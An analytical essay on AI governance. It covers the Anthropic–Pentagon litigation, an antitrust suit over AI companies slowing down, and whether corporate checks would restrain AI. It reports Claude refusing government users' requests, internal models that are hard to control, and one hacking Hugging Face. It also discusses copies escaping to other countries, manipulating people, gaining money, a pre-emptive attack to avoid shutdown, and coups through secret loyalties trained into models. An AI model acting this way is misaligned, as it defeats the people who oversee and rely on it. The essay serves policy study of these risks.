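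On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulation. He also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

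The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. That standard is easier to meet than one about adversaries, and the law also lets the government delay notice in urgent cases. Lin judged a wider set of actions, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors. But on free speech, the judges disagreed about the government's motives, which differences between the statutes can't explain.

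They also emphasized different facts about the technology, and both can be right. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot reach a model it has already delivered, while Katsas stressed what it had put into the model beforehand. The refusals Lin discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Still, a customer cannot be sure from testing alone how a model will behave in every situation. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The judges were worried about the AI system as well as the company that made it. The worry about the system applies to other developers too, since Lin noted that the government had conceded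 that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)) and that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court complained that contractors could no longer tell what counts as a risk (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic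 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The appeal was still open in mid-November.

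The Pentagon's purchases were only a small part of the pressure on Anthropic. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told Lin that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if they took effect again. Much of the threat was that other customers would leave, because they might lose their own government work if they kept dealing with Anthropic. The government could make this threat in three days, without a new law or a trial. Anthropic won an order blocking part of it within four weeks, which Alibaba and Didi had no realistic way to do in China.

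The government needed Anthropic too. Agencies had up to six months to phase out Claude, and in April White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of Hegseth's order. A single AI company that refuses to supply a government has little power over it if competitors will accept the contract.

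### Whether AI companies may agree to slow down

Competition makes it hard for one AI company to slow down alone, so some executives want to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging developers to cooperate in slowing their progress and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies under antitrust law. They argue that the rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, so subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

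Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. A company that slows down on its own breaks no antitrust law, even if its rivals independently do the same. Executives can publicly support an idea without promising each other to carry it out. But companies can also make an agreement in public, and the answers came within hours. The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, but no court had certified them as a class by early October (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

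If there was an agreement, safety may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could probably defend a shared safety test, because it might improve their products without limiting competition much. An agreement to delay new models is harder to defend, because its supporters believe that competition to build them quickly makes AI dangerous.

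Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them by granting a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The two may have had different activities in mind, since OpenAI can strengthen its own safeguards without permission but would run a much greater legal risk by discussing release dates with Google.

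Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose structuring the safety talks without an exemption. Prices rose after the US government let companies coordinate in the 1930s, which gives some reason for suspicion. AI companies could use safety talks to share business plans or to agree on standards that new competitors could not afford to meet.

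But the lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey published in November 2026, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies what the government does not intend to challenge, but customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. Only Congress could remove that risk, and it has partly done so before. Since 1984, companies that register a joint research project with the government have had to pay only the actual losses if they lose an antitrust case over it.

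A narrow law of that kind could protect joint safety testing while leaving agreements on prices and release dates illegal. To slow AI development, Congress could instead impose the same limits on every developer, so the companies would not need an agreement with one another. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. Trump had dismissed the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy" a few days before the lawsuit, and the accord he signed later that month was voluntary.

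## Whether the old checks would hold without human staff, customers and courts

The Pentagon could pressure Anthropic in 2026 because the company had customers to lose, and Anthropic could resist because it could go to court. Grace suggested that companies may have stayed under control because they need people who can refuse to cooperate. Several of her critics think AI will remove that need. AI companies still needed such people as of December 2026, though Anthropic was relying on its researchers for less of the work than at the start of the year. AI systems already lack most of the old dependences, since they draw no wages, own nothing and have no careers to protect, but they still need chips and electricity.

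### Why size does not make a company quick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the comparison with companies before Grace made her version of it. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he concedes that companies beat individuals at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers. But people cannot divide up every kind of thinking. Even a company as large as Microsoft could have done little better at the board game Go in 2010 than send its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat the rest of the world in a game played over the internet.

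A simple calculation shows why adding employees does so little to improve a company's best strategy. Suppose each employee proposes one strategy, and their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten proposals will average about 131, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Adding 900 people to the first hundred improves the best strategy by only a tenth. Real companies probably do worse, because colleagues have similar ideas and managers do not always recognize the best one.

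Yudkowsky adds that a company does not think faster as it grows, because a thousand people cannot finish one train of thought a thousand times faster than one person can. A company also cannot redesign its employees' brains. An AI system might think much faster than a person, run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and improve its own design.

Most of the historical controls on corporations were slow. The US government took about five years to break up Standard Oil, and spent thirteen on its case against IBM before giving up. It could take that long because the companies' plans also unfolded over years. If an AI system could carry out a harmful plan in a week, only something like China's action against Didi, which took days, would be close to fast enough.

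The reply supports the third step of the case that Grace criticizes, that AI systems with bad goals could take control of the future. It does not support the first two steps, that the systems will have goals and that the goals will be bad. It also applies much less to AI companies, as long as people run them. Yudkowsky points out that the law can punish managers personally, and that a manager who commits a crime for the company gets only part of the benefit. Although a model cannot be imprisoned, both points still apply to the managers of an AI company.

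Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also argue that a company has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else, because it employs a tiny part of humanity and finds even those people hard to coordinate. They think Grace is wrong to focus on AI systems only somewhat more capable than a person. Developers will keep building more capable systems, they argue, so the question is whether developers will stop before one can overpower humanity.

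One commenter objected that this threshold moves too, because people will get better at controlling AI systems and may use some of them to watch the others. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI systems or people's ability to control them will improve faster, and whether the systems would work together against the people relying on them.

### People who can refuse

Commenters on Grace's essay argued that a company's own employees restrain it. Employees often work against each other, particularly in large organizations. Most would refuse to do something terrible, and a big conspiracy is likely to leak.

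How much protection this gives depends on how many people a plan needs. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it, and they decide independently. The chance that all *n* of them go along is 0.98ⁿ:

| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses or reports it |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 90% |

On these numbers, the check largely disappears well before AI has replaced everyone. In reality it could be stronger, because employees talk to one another and one refusal may lead to many. It could also be weaker, because a leader can pick the twenty most loyal people, and some staff will go along with a great deal, as the East India Company's men did when they kept collecting taxes during a famine.

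For AI systems the calculation looks different, because a thousand copies of the same model will probably make the same choice, so in effect *n* is one. A model that reliably refused criminal orders might be a better safeguard than a human staff, but if its training failed or somebody retrained it, there would be no colleague to object. Governments may not want this safeguard, since part of the Pentagon's case against Claude was that it had refused government users' requests.

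Another objection to Grace is that she chose the wrong organizations. The American and Chinese governments are larger and more powerful than any company, so they are a better guide to what very capable organizations do. Governments also have a more alarming record than companies. They have built large stocks of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. Companies might also have built nuclear arsenals if governments had let them.

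This record does not prove the third step, since no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. But it makes Grace's comparison much less reassuring. Companies have mostly had a stronger state above them, while the strongest states have had only rival states and their own people to restrain them. AI companies are in the same position as other companies, but an AI system more capable than any government would be in the position of the strongest states.

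### States that no longer need their people

If a state's own people are one of the few restraints on it, it matters why the state listens to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does so largely because it needs them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers and police who will follow orders, and officials and judges who will apply the law. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

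The danger they describe does not require any AI system to plot against people:

1. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or faster, and because competitors are doing the same.
2. People earn a smaller share of income, so they have less influence as workers and as customers.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and use AI for policing and administration, so ignoring their citizens costs them less.
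4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence governments, which become less likely to correct them.

In the milder outcome, people become richer but lose their say in what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would leave citizens dependent for money on a state that no longer needed them.

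The first step is already happening in some jobs, though nobody knows how far it will go. The third step is less certain. People would keep the legal right to vote if they stopped paying income tax. But elections work because officials hand over power and soldiers refuse to help anyone who won't. If AI systems did those jobs, elections would depend on whether the systems obeyed the law or the person in office.

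The claim that institutions look after the people they need also has exceptions in history. The East India Company depended on Bengal's peasants for nearly all of its revenue there, yet it let them starve because its soldiers could take the taxes by force. Being needed protected people only when they could withhold something, as American tea drinkers could by refusing to buy. People who had no such power before AI therefore have less to lose from it than Kulveit and colleagues imply.

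Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, based on countries that live on oil. The governments of these countries have little financial reason to educate people whose work they do not tax, and many of their citizens have stayed poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies, and to be worse than oil because it will not run out and can also replace the security forces.

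Oil countries have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and had each kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's ruler seems to have spent money on his people because of the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

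Norway did better still. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the proceeds. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway is only a partial test. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, so it has only partly replaced the government's need for its citizens' money, and the government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and civil servants.

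*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power without the many helpers a coup normally needs. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone with access to a model's training could give the model a secret loyalty before others use it. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

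These people could be politicians or the executives of an AI company. The argument depends on AI systems following their orders, but not on the first two steps of the case Grace attacks, because the bad goals belong to humans. This risk is also connected to the risk from the AI systems themselves, because a ruler who had replaced his army with AI would have nobody left to send against the AI if it stopped obeying him.

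### How far AI companies still need staff

Anthropic wants to need fewer people for its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's October filing for its stock market listing that its core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). It also "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), up from less than 1% in February. Both estimates come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and rely on ratings by the company's own models. People still supervise the work that Claude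 leads.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Google DeepMind gave a more modest account in October 2026. It said AI wrote most of its production code too, but a person still had to steer or contribute to most code changes, and the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

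In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

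These results are compatible, because a model can lead a quarter of a company's projects while people choose the projects and catch the mistakes. The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much the company depends on its staff. If people do only one task in ten but nothing can go ahead without it, they can stop everything by walking out, as Anglo-Iranian's British technicians did in Iran. The number of staff matters too, because a company can more easily pay off or hand-pick fifty people than five thousand.

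Staff at an AI company have already overruled their board once by threatening to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned within days. The employees had used their leverage to protect an executive from the board that was supposed to restrain him.

Employees can also talk to outsiders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some of them want their employers to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The public would know much less about unreleased models if AI did all the research on them.

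An AI system currently depends on these employees too, because they maintain its machines and decide what to train next. As models take over that work, the company and the system stop depending on the employees at the same time.

### Models that customers never see

Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 each, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). It needs their business, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. LeMagIT lists those commitments and the volatility of Anthropic's largest customers among the risks to the company's stability.

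These sums buy investors less control than might be expected. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. New stockholders can refuse to put in more money, but they cannot easily replace the people in charge. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and spent little of it, so a refusal would not hurt the company right away, but its computing bills would eventually make it need more money.

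The link between customers and models could weaken sooner. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have found these unreleased models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. One option is to sell products, in science or business for example, that rely on the strongest models without giving customers the models.

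A company that kept its strongest model internal would still need customers, so a boycott could still hurt it. But its customers would not know what that model could do, and outside researchers could not test it. Keeping a dangerous model from the public prevents some misuse, but it does not protect the company from the model, which may be working on the company's own code and computers. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

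Outside inspectors could learn some of what customers no longer would. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. But the plan is voluntary, and a company under pressure could end such an arrangement when it was most needed.

Customers never had much direct control over the AI system. If they stop paying, the developer may switch a model off, but a model used internally can keep running without any customers.

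### What an AI system can own

AI companies are still firmly subject to the law. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware corporation with a named chief executive and an address in San Francisco. Courts have the same powers over it as over any other Delaware corporation, and since going public it must also answer to securities regulators and new stockholders.

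An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own an account for a court to freeze. It might still control money, for instance by holding the passwords to a cryptocurrency wallet or by persuading a person to open a bank account and follow its instructions. A court could act against the bank or the person, but only if someone had identified them.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may already let software run a company of its own. A person would set up a limited liability company with himself as its only member, sign an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides, and then resign. The program would in effect control a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Critics reply that many state laws dissolve a company that has no members, usually after 90 days. One suggested workaround is to have two such companies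 own each other. More simply, a human director can approve everything an AI system recommends, even in Delaware, which requires a corporation's directors to be human.

The state could seize an AI-run company's assets and cancel its registration, so the methods in the historical record would apply to it. The company would also give an AI system a way to build up wealth, which Grace thought such systems lacked. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki worried that states competing for incorporation fees would make AI-run companies hard to prevent, much as that competition weakened the old limits in corporate charters.

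In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting some AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that an AI system that expects people to shut it down has little to lose by attacking first, but one that profits from trade has a reason to keep the peace. This could work while people have something the system wants and cannot take. Like the argument from corporations, it fails once the system no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

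### Chips, electricity and data centres

AI has done least to weaken companies' dependence on physical supplies. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems fully take over the work of improving themselves, but the supply of computing power still limits how fast they progress. Anthropic has made $800 billion of commitments, which suggests how much computing power it expects to need.

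Suppliers are a strong check on AI companies, because a handful of other firms control the chips and most of the data centres. The American government has already shown that it can withhold chips from an entire country. These suppliers also employ many people, so an AI company with no staff would still depend on factory engineers and electricians elsewhere. Those workers would know much less about what they were helping to build than AI companies' own researchers do now.

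Suppliers may hesitate to use their power over an AI developer. A cloud company counting on hundreds of billions of dollars from the developer would hurt itself by cutting it off. A government might hesitate too, if its army or tax revenue relied on the same data centres. In the same way, the Bank of England bargained successfully with a state that needed its loans.

An AI system cannot run without chips and power, so whoever controls its machines can switch it off if they know where it is running. A court order to shut down a building in Virginia would not stop a copy in another country. An unauthorized copy of one of the largest models is harder to hide than ordinary malicious software because it needs many chips, but more efficient models would need fewer. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking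 of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a system will stay on the machines its developer chose.

People also have to want to switch an AI system off, and Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable one to be good at manipulating them and to overcome its lack of physical resources quickly. If he is right, controlling the electricity might not help for long. But building a chip factory takes years even for experts with ample money, and a system that disabled the human supply chain before it had its own would endanger itself. Physical supplies probably give people real leverage over AI systems for as long as humans build and maintain the machines, but that leverage is useful only if people notice the danger before they lose it.

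### Slow adoption, and AI on the side of the state

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make perhaps the best case that institutions can keep up. They accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. A hospital with a better model still has to rewrite its procedures and satisfy its regulators. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose output is easy to check and on open-ended ones, which fits Epoch AI's results.

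If they are right, governments will have time to notice problems and correct them, as they eventually did with railroads and oil. The argument is strongest against Kulveit and colleagues, whose first step requires AI to replace people throughout the economy. It is weaker for the AI companies' own research. Anthropic can put a new model to work on its code without first persuading a hospital or a regulator, and the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

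States could also use AI to read a company's records far faster than human staff can, and so catch more violations. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, that means smaller fines can deter violations. AI could also give regulators some of the technical knowledge that the Federal Communications Commission lacked when it had to take the word of Bell's engineers. But companies would also use AI to improve their legal work and lobbying, so it is hard to say which side would gain more.

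This help carries a political risk. A state with enough AI to control the largest AI companies might no longer need its citizens' cooperation, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. Legislatures and courts would have to control how officials used the AI, and they would be safer doing so while the police and the army were still human.

The state would also probably buy its AI from the companies it was trying to regulate. If a regulator checked a company's models with that company's own software, it could miss problems that the software failed to detect or was built to hide. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk and let the regulator drop a supplier it no longer trusted, as the Pentagon could in its dispute with Anthropic.
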